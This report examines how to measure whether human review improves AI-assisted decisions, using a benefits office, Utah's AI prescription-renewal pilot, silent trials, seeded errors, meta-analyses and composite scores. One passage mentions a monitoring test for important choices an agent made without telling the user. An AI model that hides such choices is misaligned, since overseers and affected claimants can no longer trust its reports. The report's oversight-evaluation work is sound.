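Later outcomes can show whether review helped, even if the reviewer could not have known at the time. Suppose payroll records eventually settle 200 of the 1,000 claims and show that the AI was right on 190. Reviewers overrode it on 12 of the 200, correcting 3 errors and replacing 9 right answers with wrong ones, so review lowered accuracy from 95% to 92%. This result applies only to claims that payroll records can settle, which may be the easiest ones for the AI. It doesn't help determine how to read "regularly", because no later event shows which interpretation was correct, although a binding tribunal ruling could decide the matter for future claims.

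Reviewers can also check parts of an output when they can't judge the whole. A caseworker who can't tell whether the AI has weighed a complicated medical history correctly can still confirm that the quoted report is in the file, that the dates match and that the sums add up. In a long agent task, it is hard to know which parts to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and point to evidence that the user can verify. Such a monitor could, for example, show the caseworker the line where the agent left overtime out of the claimant's income.

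A decision can be unsound even when every statement that reviewers can check is correct. In the coin-flip trial, two analysts could write flawless code, make defensible choices and reach opposite recommendations. The office should therefore report the share of checkable statements that are correct separately from any judgement of the decision. Where more than one choice is defensible, it can rerun the case with the alternative and record whether the decision changes. For example, if a claimant qualifies whether or not overtime counts, the AI's choice about overtime didn't affect the decision.

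The office can measure the catch rate directly on cases with known answers, provided the answers come from someone other than the reviewers being tested. The answers might come from old claims that a tribunal has settled, or from more skilled people with more time, as with the labels that Jain and colleagues used. These cases are likely to be easier than those nobody can settle, so a good catch rate on them may not carry over. The office can group the known cases by difficulty to see whether the catch rate falls as cases get harder. If reviewers catch 70% of errors in the easiest third and 30% in the hardest, the office has no basis for assuming that they catch even 30% in still harder claims.

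## How are these measures gathered before launch and in daily use?

The benefits office can measure the AI's accuracy before any reviewer has seen its advice, but it can measure the catch rate only once reviewers start using the system, and it can't learn much about very rare errors until they have used it on thousands of claims. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out a sequence of tests that would suit other fields too. Developers test the model on past data, then on data from other places and periods. These tests are followed by a silent trial, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial and surveillance after launch. A deployer can add a test on simulated cases before the advice reaches live decisions.

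| Stage | What the office can measure | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | AI accuracy, calibration, caseworkers' unaided accuracy | How advice changes decisions |
| Simulated cases with real staff | Catch rate, wrong-override rate, reliance rates | Whether staff behave the same way under real workloads |
| Small supervised release | Override rate, reasons, time taken, common errors | Rare errors, and results compared with no AI |
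| Randomised comparison | Effect of the advice on decisions and claimants | Whether the effect lasts |
| Routine monitoring | Changes over time, rarer errors | What would have happened without AI |

### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its outputs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual stays.

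Because caseworkers decide the same claims unaided, a silent trial also shows how the AI's errors overlap with theirs. Suppose the overlap is the same as in the over-reliance example, with both right on 780 of 1,000 claims and at least one right on 960. On yes-or-no claims, a reviewer who later sees the advice will give either their own answer or the AI's. If their own answers stay as good as before, final accuracy will be between 78% and 96%. The silent trial can't narrow that range, because where accuracy falls within it depends on how reviewers respond to the advice.

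*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published silent trials, the great majority of which reported technical performance. Far fewer checked outputs against what was clinically true of the patients, and the trials reported relatively little about how people would interact with the system. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can't directly establish whether a system saves staff time.

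The data may also change at launch. Once caseworkers know the AI reads what they type, they may fill in the form differently, as some Polish job counsellors did to get the profile they wanted.

### Real staff, simulated cases

The office can next give its own reviewers closed claims with known answers and AI advice attached. Nobody's income is at stake, so the office can include as many wrong recommendations as it likes. To see how reviewers handle 100 errors, it would need 1,000 ordinary claims if the AI is right 90% of the time, but only 200 claims if half the advice in the set is wrong.

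But a reviewer who finds a mistake in every second file will soon start looking for them, and reviewers also know they are taking a test, so the catch rate will probably be higher than in daily work. The office could give some reviewers a set with a realistic 10% error rate to see how much difference the higher error rate makes. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends checking at this stage for automation bias (a tendency to follow a machine's advice), fatigue from too many alerts, and whether the system simply adds work. It recommends a real-world pilot only if the system passes, with explicit human approval and a tested fallback.

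### The first live decisions

In a small supervised release, reviewers' responses to the advice affect real people for the first time. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends studying overrides and automation bias at this stage, in line with DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions. The guideline asks researchers to identify the system's version and describe how users saw its outputs. They should also report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, whether it changed their minds, and how their performance changed with experience.

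Those items would be useful in a benefits office too, but following the guideline doesn't make a study good. A team that never measured how users improved with practice can satisfy that item by saying so and explaining why. DECIDE-AI also treats a comparison group as optional, since early studies are usually too small to show whether a system works better than current practice.

To calculate the measures later, the office needs a record of each decision. For one claim, it might look like this:

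| Field | Example | Why the office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model 3.2, prompt 14 | To separate results before and after an update |
| What the reviewer saw | "Refuse", 95% confidence, two payslips, no medical letter | To judge the decision on the information available |
| First judgement | Grant | To calculate the reliance rates |
| AI advice | Refuse | To calculate the AI's accuracy |
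| Final decision | Refuse | To calculate the catch rate and wrong-override rate |
| Time taken | 3 minutes 10 seconds | To spot hurried approval or unusual hesitation |
| Reason | "Income over the limit" | To find the source of the error |
| Later outcome | Appeal allowed: one payslip was her son's | To supply a reference answer |

In this claim, the reviewer abandoned a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. Without a record of the reviewer's first judgement, the office would know only that the reviewer had accepted a wrong refusal. Recording the first judgement for a random sample of claims is enough.

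The office has to save the reviewer's screen at the time of the decision, because it may be impossible to recreate later. Suppose the missing medical letter arrives two days after the decision. Someone who opens the file six months later will see the letter and may conclude that the reviewer ignored it. The provider may also have recalibrated the AI, so that the same claim now shows 60% confidence instead of 95%.

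In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) writes that many organisations can show that someone overrode an AI, but far fewer can show what that person was looking at. Royce Priem adds in a reply that whether the person could still intervene is also specific to that moment. These are practitioners' opinions, and Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records, but the technical point is sound. Instead of storing a picture, the office could store the exact data displayed and the version of the page layout. Either way, the records will contain medical and financial details, so the office should limit who can open them and how long it keeps them.

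### How much 250 clean cases prove

A supervised release often ends after a fixed number of cases, and it is easy to overestimate what a clean run proves. If the true rate of serious errors is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

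| Cases with no serious error | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 250 cases without a serious error, the AI could still be making one in about 1 in 83 cases. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If one error turns up in the 250 cases, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 53, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 cases with no further errors.

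The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The result applies only to cases like those in the release, so an office that starts with its simplest claims learns little about the difficult ones.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. A physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. Published accounts differ on how long that phase should last. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and Healthesystems put the threshold at the first 250 patients.

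The difference matters because the pilot covers about 190 drugs. If physicians review 250 decisions per class and find no serious errors, the 1.2% limit applies to each class separately. If they review 250 patients in all, they will see an average of little more than one patient per drug, which is almost no evidence about any particular drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often the AI and physicians agree, with separate rates for accepted and denied requests. Separate rates are useful because a combined rate could hide a system that approves too readily.

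TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalated to a physician | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought this overly cautious |

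A second physician then reviewed the renewals for which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the AI's score. No second review is reported for the 91% that the first physician approved, where a colleague might have found problems. The 97% is therefore a fair measure of how often some physician would accept the renewal, but a poor estimate of how often the AI was right.

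The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have been unable to tell. The percentages are also less precise than they look. If the sample was 250 requests, with 180 recommended for renewal, the 91% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Utah has started an independent review, which could help with some of these problems if its physicians contact patients or check their full records.

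The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, according to the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

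Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good argument for the first phase, but it can't justify the next one because the safeguard changes. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in its first phase, however, when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it after seven months.

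Accounts of the second phase differ too. Healthesystems describes physicians checking every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. If all 1,000 checks found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be up to 0.3%. With a sample of 100, it could be up to 3%, which is weaker evidence than the first phase would give. Either way, the patient may already have the drug by the time a physician finds the mistake.

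### Comparing people with and without the AI

A supervised release doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. To find out, the office can randomly assign claims to reviewers who see the AI's advice or to reviewers who don't. It can also run the AI on the second group's claims without showing the reviewers its advice, then score the advice for both groups. This measures the performance of humans alone, the AI alone and humans with the AI, without letting the AI decide any claims.

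The trial has to be large. Suppose caseworkers decide 92% of claims correctly alone and 94.2% with the AI. The office would need about 2,100 claims in each group, all with reference answers, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned each reviewer to a single group, because claims decided by the same person tend to reflect that person's habits. With 50 claims per reviewer and a modest correlation of 0.05 between the same reviewer's claims, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to more than 7,000 per group. Assigning claims individually requires fewer of them, but reviewers may then apply what they learn from the AI to the claims they decide without it.

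The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for British police forces that adopt AI, calls a randomised trial the most robust method and suggests before-and-after comparisons where a trial isn't feasible. It also tells forces to find out how staff use the tool, including whether they just accept its outputs. Without that information, a force whose trial finds no benefit may not be able to tell whether the tool was bad or staff didn't use it.

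TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in UK general practice, had this difficulty. The device records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds and predicts whether a patient has a weakened heart, an irregular rhythm or valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 practices either to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. After 12 months, practices given the stethoscopes had 0.94 times the control group's rate of new heart failure diagnoses (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no benefit from giving practices the device.

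Doctors had hardly used the stethoscope. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, which covered at most 1.8% of the 701,933 people registered at the practices. If the stethoscope had doubled the diagnosis rate among a typical 1.8% of patients, total diagnoses would have risen by only 1.8%, and the confidence interval doesn't exclude a rise that small.

Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that patients examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to receive a new heart failure diagnosis as patients examined without it. This is much weaker evidence than the main result because doctors chose when to use the device, and they would tend to use it on patients who were breathless or had swollen ankles. Such patients would be more likely to have heart failure with or without the AI.

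Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the stethoscope added steps to appointments and didn't connect well with electronic records. The disappointing main result is the relevant one for a health service deciding whether to buy thousands of them, unless the service can fix those problems. The benefits office should likewise log whether reviewers opened the AI's advice, and calculate the overall effect with the unopened cases included.

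### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a well-run trial may lack outcomes for many of its cases, because the decision can determine what anyone later finds out. In the standard example, bail, if a judge detains a defendant, nobody can learn whether that person would have committed another offence if released. Medicine has a similar problem called partial verification, which *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) lists among the biases in its field. A laboratory can examine a whole nodule only if a surgeon has removed it.

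Scoring an AI only on observed outcomes can be badly misleading. Judges release the people they consider safe, so the results would leave out the AI's mistakes about everyone else.

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round part of this problem, which they set out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They randomise which cases come with the AI's recommendation. Suppose a court does this with 2,000 defendants:

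| Result | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 600 | 615 |
| Released, new offence | 100 | 105 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would commit no offence if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone released 600 of these people and so detained N − 600 unnecessarily. The judge with AI released 615 and so detained N − 615 unnecessarily. The difference is 15 whatever N is, so the AI led to 15 fewer unnecessary detentions. It also led to 5 more new offences, which the court can count directly. If a new offence is as bad as three unnecessary detentions, the two effects cancel out.

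The method works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It can also give only a range for the AI alone. If the AI would have released 40 of the people whom the judge detained, anywhere from none to all 40 might have offended if released. The researchers applied the method to a trial of a risk score in Wisconsin and found that the score's recommendations did not significantly improve a judge's cash bail decisions.

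The benefits office has the same gap if it discovers that people are ineligible only after paying them. Unlike a court, it can fill much of the gap by paying experts to re-examine a random sample of refused claims, because eligibility depends on facts that already exist.

### Planting errors in daily work

After launch, the office still needs to know whether its reviewers are paying attention, which is hard to measure when a good AI makes few mistakes for them to catch. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who may work for years without seeing a bomb. To test them, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they spotted it, and the airport gets a detection rate without waiting for a real attack.

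A seeded error in the benefits office would be a wrong recommendation that someone has placed among the real ones. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The office can also use it to estimate how many genuine errors they miss. Suppose they correct 60 genuine errors over the same period:

estimated total errors = errors corrected / catch rate on seeded errors = 60 / 0.60 = 100

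That would mean 40 errors got through. But seeded errors are often more obvious than genuine ones. If reviewers catch only 40% of genuine errors, the total is 150 and they missed 90.

The risks are greater than at an airport, where a false image delays a passenger briefly. A planted refusal that a reviewer approves could stop someone's income. Suppose the office plants 50 errors a month in live claims, reviewers miss 20 of them, and the software meant to intercept the missed ones fails 1% of the time. The tests alone would cause about two wrong decisions a year. Planting copies of closed claims under invented names, with no connection to the payment system, would be safer, provided reviewers can't recognise them. The office should tell reviewers that it plants claims, and should exclude those claims from its override rate. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff may start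 warning each other about suspicious files.

### Keeping the evidence current

Seeded errors cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant, so the office also has to continue its blind rechecks of ordinary decisions, including both acceptances and overrides. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about AI systems that grade clinical text, recommend analysing any extra sample of high-risk cases separately from the random sample.

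Problems take longer to detect when the sample is small. With 94.2% final accuracy, 5.8% of decisions are wrong. If that rate doubled, the office would need to recheck about 150 claims to have roughly an 80% chance of noticing, which would take three months at 50 claims a month. The office should therefore decide in advance what result would make it go back to an earlier version or stop using the AI, to avoid arguing about the threshold while errors accumulate. It is unclear how often organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in use in health care, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

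Updates make the problem harder because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, a provider can change the underlying model while the product name stays the same. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation even after a change to the prompt or the interface. If the provider updates the AI every month and the office rechecks 50 claims a month, it will never have more than 50 checked claims for the current version. Even if all 50 are right, the error rate could be almost 6%. The office can quickly run each new version on a fixed set of claims with known answers to see whether the AI's accuracy has changed, but it has to test reviewers again with the new version to find out whether they still catch its mistakes.

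## Can the measures be reduced to one score?

After a few months of daily use, the benefits office may have a dozen figures about its AI, including accuracy, calibration, the catch rate and the two reliance rates. A manager choosing between two systems would prefer one number. The accuracy of the model alone is a poor guide to the decisions claimants receive, though it is the easiest figure to get because the provider has usually measured it already. A composite, which is a weighted sum of several measures, can help, but it can properly combine far fewer measures than the office has collected.

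### A more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions

Suppose the provider offers a new version that is right on 95% of claims instead of 90%. Reviewers still spoil 2% of right answers, but the new version's mistakes are harder to spot, so they catch only 5% of them instead of 60%. Final accuracy, a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c, then falls:

| Version | AI alone | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
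| Old | 90% | 60% | 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 94.2% |
| New | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 93.35% |

The new version makes half as many errors as the old one, but about 67 claimants in 1,000 get a wrong decision, up from 58. This can happen only if the catch rate drops steeply. If reviewers caught more than 22% of the new version's errors, it would lead to fewer wrong decisions than the old one.

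On accuracy alone, the office would do best to use the new version without review, since 95% is higher than both reviewed results, so the example doesn't support keeping the old version. But the office needs to know the catch rate to compare these options.

An AI's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how accurate people are when they use it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks that used the same interface. People were 55% accurate alone at detecting fake hotel reviews and 69% accurate with the AI. They were 81% accurate alone at classifying pictures of birds and 90% accurate with the AI, 21 points higher than with the AI on the reviews.

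The study in which members of the public used chatbots to assess medical scenarios adds a further difficulty, because the models' ranking depended on the measure. Bean and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Chose the right course of action alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
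| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Working alone, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing a course of action. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions without users, but it named them at the highest rate in conversation, although the margins of error, about six points, overlap. Its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average, again with overlapping margins. People using any of the models were no better at choosing a course of action than the control group.

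Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the gap between models and their users may have changed. Results also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Students with an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases differed from those in Bean and colleagues' study, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, but it suggests that no single score for a model holds for all its users.

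Even when no users are involved, a model's result can depend on the test's format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), GPT-5.2 got an asthma case right in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick from four lettered options, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. That case was chosen because models had failed on it, and across a wider set of cases the two formats differed by only about four points.

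### What the meta-analyses can and can't settle

A deployer without its own results might look for an average across published experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues have now followed their 2024 meta-analysis with a second, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe and which covers only experiments with generative AI. The standardised differences are similar:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
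|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge may care most about the first row, but an office that could let the AI decide alone also needs the second. Most researchers don't collect the data for the second row. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI alone.

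For the 2026 update, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. Errors in that process could affect the exact figures, but the pattern matches the 2024 analysis, which humans carried out on an almost entirely different set of studies.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks (−0.27), but not on tasks that involved creating something (+0.19, which could be chance). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. About 94% of the variation among the 2026 results reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

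Some of the poor results may come from how researchers design experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which any participants learned whether their answers were right. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (+0.30, though the interval includes zero). When people received explanations but no feedback, the two together did worse than the better one alone (−0.31). None of the studies randomised feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Still, a benefits office that tells its reviewers how appeals turned out might do better than the average.

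The method of combining people and AI also matters. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person usually made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when researchers instead combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports such gains across more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. The gains arose because people and AI made different mistakes.

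### Sound studies that don't join up

An office can't reliably predict the accuracy of final decisions by putting a new version's accuracy into the formula with a catch rate measured on an old version. With the new version's 95% accuracy and last year's catch rate of 60%, the formula predicts 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 96.1%, but claimants actually get 93.35%. Both inputs were sound measurements, but the 60% describes how reviewers handled the old version's mistakes.

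Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states the general problem as a non-composition principle:

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not together imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use. C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the argument that draws the first and then the second. Evidence that is good enough for each inference isn't necessarily good enough for the whole argument.

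One study's conclusion can serve as the next one's starting point only if both cover the same system or workflow, cases, working conditions, outcome and period, or if there is evidence that any differences don't matter. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a search-based tool. Neither figure accounts for precedents that the tool fails to find. If it omits an important precedent on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for themselves, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective.

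Companies have made a similar unsupported inference, advertising legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, products from two major vendors hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The argument can also fail when the studies match in all five respects. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the final result after review. Then

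P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The formula needs the chance that review succeeds for a given draft from a system with a given score. A study that pools several systems gives only P(Z | D), the chance for a given draft regardless of its source. That is a safe substitute if the benchmark score adds no information about review once we know the state of the draft. It isn't safe if high-scoring systems make more plausible mistakes.

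In the benefits office, this error would reverse the ranking of the two versions. Suppose the same reviewers check 1,000 claims with each version. They catch 60 of the old version's 100 errors and about 2.5 of the new version's 50, a pooled catch rate of 42%. Applying that rate to both gives a predicted final accuracy of 92.4% for the old version and 95.2% for the new one, although the old version leads to better decisions.

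### A law firm tests its own memos

Reynolds uses a longer invented case to show what a firm could do instead. An employment-law practice in Ontario wants an AI tool that searches its legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The developer offers as evidence a high score on legal questions that came with the relevant materials. The firm tests the whole workflow on two kinds of request, using 200 past files for each. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers independently list the authorities each memo must cite.

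The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of the search results. It sets two conditions in advance for each kind of request. The highest plausible rate of seriously defective memos, at 95% confidence, must be below 3%, and no final memo may contain a citation that can't be traced to a source.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Dead citations after review | Verdict |
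|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Failed |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 3 | Failed |

The second row is unresolved because two defects in 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.11%. The firm could collect more cases of that kind, but it can't use the better result from the first row to resolve the second.

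These results support using the tool for one kind of request under ordinary conditions, and the firm can base its decision on them instead of on the developer's benchmark. They don't confirm that the benchmark predicts good memos, because the firm tested only one system, with one benchmark score. To find out whether higher scores go with fewer defects, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests.

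Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate this principle, and a sceptic might call it obvious. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real evaluations fail in this way. The principle still allows evidence to be combined. If the benefits office measures accuracy, the catch rate and the wrong-override rate with the same version, claims and reviewers, it can calculate final accuracy from them without any such gap.

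### What an average leaves out

Final accuracy is a better single score than model accuracy because it describes the decisions that people receive. But it gives all wrong decisions equal weight and depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of the law firm's requests were about termination clauses and 10% were about notice, its overall defect rate under ordinary conditions would be 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 9% = 1.35%. That is below 3%, but clients asking about notice would still receive a defective memo 9% of the time.

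An average can also stay the same while different people receive the wrong decisions. Suppose an update corrects the decisions on 40 claims and spoils 40 others. Reynolds uses two measures that separate these effects. If δ is the change in the score for each case, then

net change = average of δ

instability = average of |δ|

For the 1,000 claims, net change is zero and instability is 80/1,000, or 8%. In a real experiment, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median net change was 0.68 percentage points and the median instability was 6.78. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, accuracy was also nearly constant, but many labels differed.

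Instability also misses errors that persist through an update. If the office made 58 wrong decisions both before and after the update, 18 claimants got the wrong decision both times. Their scores didn't change, so they add nothing to either measure. The office has to examine the remaining errors directly.

Severity needs its own figure because a good average over mostly routine medical questions would give patients little warning of serious errors in urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that three models answered many questions about breathing problems accurately and safely, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health advised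 an assessment within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department.

An evaluator can find out who bears the errors by changing the person's demographic description while keeping the rest of the case the same. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same account of headaches, blurred vision and nausea, 30 times for each demographic description, and reports that the urgency ratings were unequal. The benefits office could run a similar test on closed files, but it would also need to compare final decisions, since reviewers might correct the difference or make it worse.

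### Weights and targets

The simplest composite gives several measures equal weight, but the measure that varies most can then dominate the score. In the reversal example, averaging final accuracy and the catch rate gives the old version (94.2 + 60)/2 = 77.1 and the new one (93.35 + 5)/2 = 49.2. Almost all of that 28-point gap comes from the catch rate. Final accuracy matters more to claimants, but it contributes less than half a point because it differs so little between the two versions.

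The composite also counts the catch rate twice, because the catch rate already affects final accuracy. Putting both measures on a 0–100 scale doesn't make a point on one worth a point on the other. Reynolds, drawing on decision theory, describes the weights in such a composite as preferences that depend on the range of results, not as neutral measures of importance. This applies to equal weights too.

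When pay or a contract depends on a score, people have a reason to raise it by the easiest route. Someone who reversed all of the old version's advice would catch every error, make every right answer wrong and leave final accuracy at 10%. The composite would be (10 + 100)/2 = 55, higher than the new version's 49.2. A more plausible reviewer would override too often. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) warn that heavy reliance on public rankings encourages developers to optimise for the test at the expense of performance elsewhere. Separate measures can be gamed too, but a false gain in one is easier to notice when the others are visible.

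### The case for a single score

Refusing to produce a score also has drawbacks. TRACE, a project that uses AI to analyse education debates in England, Scotland and Ireland, shows which findings change with the method instead of offering a "single score or final verdict". That suits an investigation whose readers can draw different conclusions. But a benefits office has to decide whether to deploy the system, and either choice means accepting some errors and costs to avoid others. If the office doesn't state how it weighed them, nobody can check the trade-off it made.

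Expected cost is the most defensible way to state it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest composite measures of this kind for settings such as radiology and bail, where rare errors can be extremely costly. For the office, a simple version is

total cost = wrong refusals × cost of each + wrong approvals × cost of each + cost of review

Say that a wrong approval costs £500 and reviewing 1,000 claims costs £10,000. The office compares the old version with review and the new version without it:

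| | Old version, with review | New version, no review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong approvals | 38 | 15 |
| Total if a wrong refusal costs £1,000 | £49,000 | £42,500 |
| Total if a wrong refusal costs £2,000 | £69,000 | £77,500 |

The new version makes fewer errors and needs no reviewers, but it refuses more eligible people. The two options cost the same when a wrong refusal costs about £1,430. This break-even figure is more useful than a list of error rates because people who disagree about the system can see which judgement they disagree on.

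Medical researchers often use a related measure, net benefit, which avoids putting a price on each result. In the office, it would be

net benefit = (eligible claimants paid − w × ineligible claimants paid) / all claims

The weight w is the number of correct payments that one wrong payment cancels out. The old version pays 15 more eligible people and 23 more ineligible ones, so it has the higher net benefit if w is below 15/23, or about 0.65. This comparison leaves out the cost of review.

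A score fixed in advance also protects against selective reporting. If a system is no better than the current one on any of 20 independent measures, it may still look better on some by luck. With a 5% chance on each measure, the chance of looking better on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The provider could then advertise that measure. It couldn't do so if the office had chosen a single formula, including the weights, before seeing the results.

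### Minimum standards first, then costs

These arguments establish that the office needs one decision and a rule set in advance. They don't establish that it needs one score. The law firm reached a clear verdict on each kind of request with two separate conditions, and a low defect rate couldn't make up for a dead citation. The benefits office could likewise require, before any test, that

- final accuracy is at least the 92% that caseworkers achieve alone
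- wrong refusals make up no more than 3% of claims overall, and no more than 4% in any group large enough to test
- experts find no uncorrected error that would cause irreversible harm.

The new version without review would fail, because it wrongly refuses 3.5% of claimants. Its savings couldn't compensate for that, even if the office valued a wrong refusal at only £1,000.

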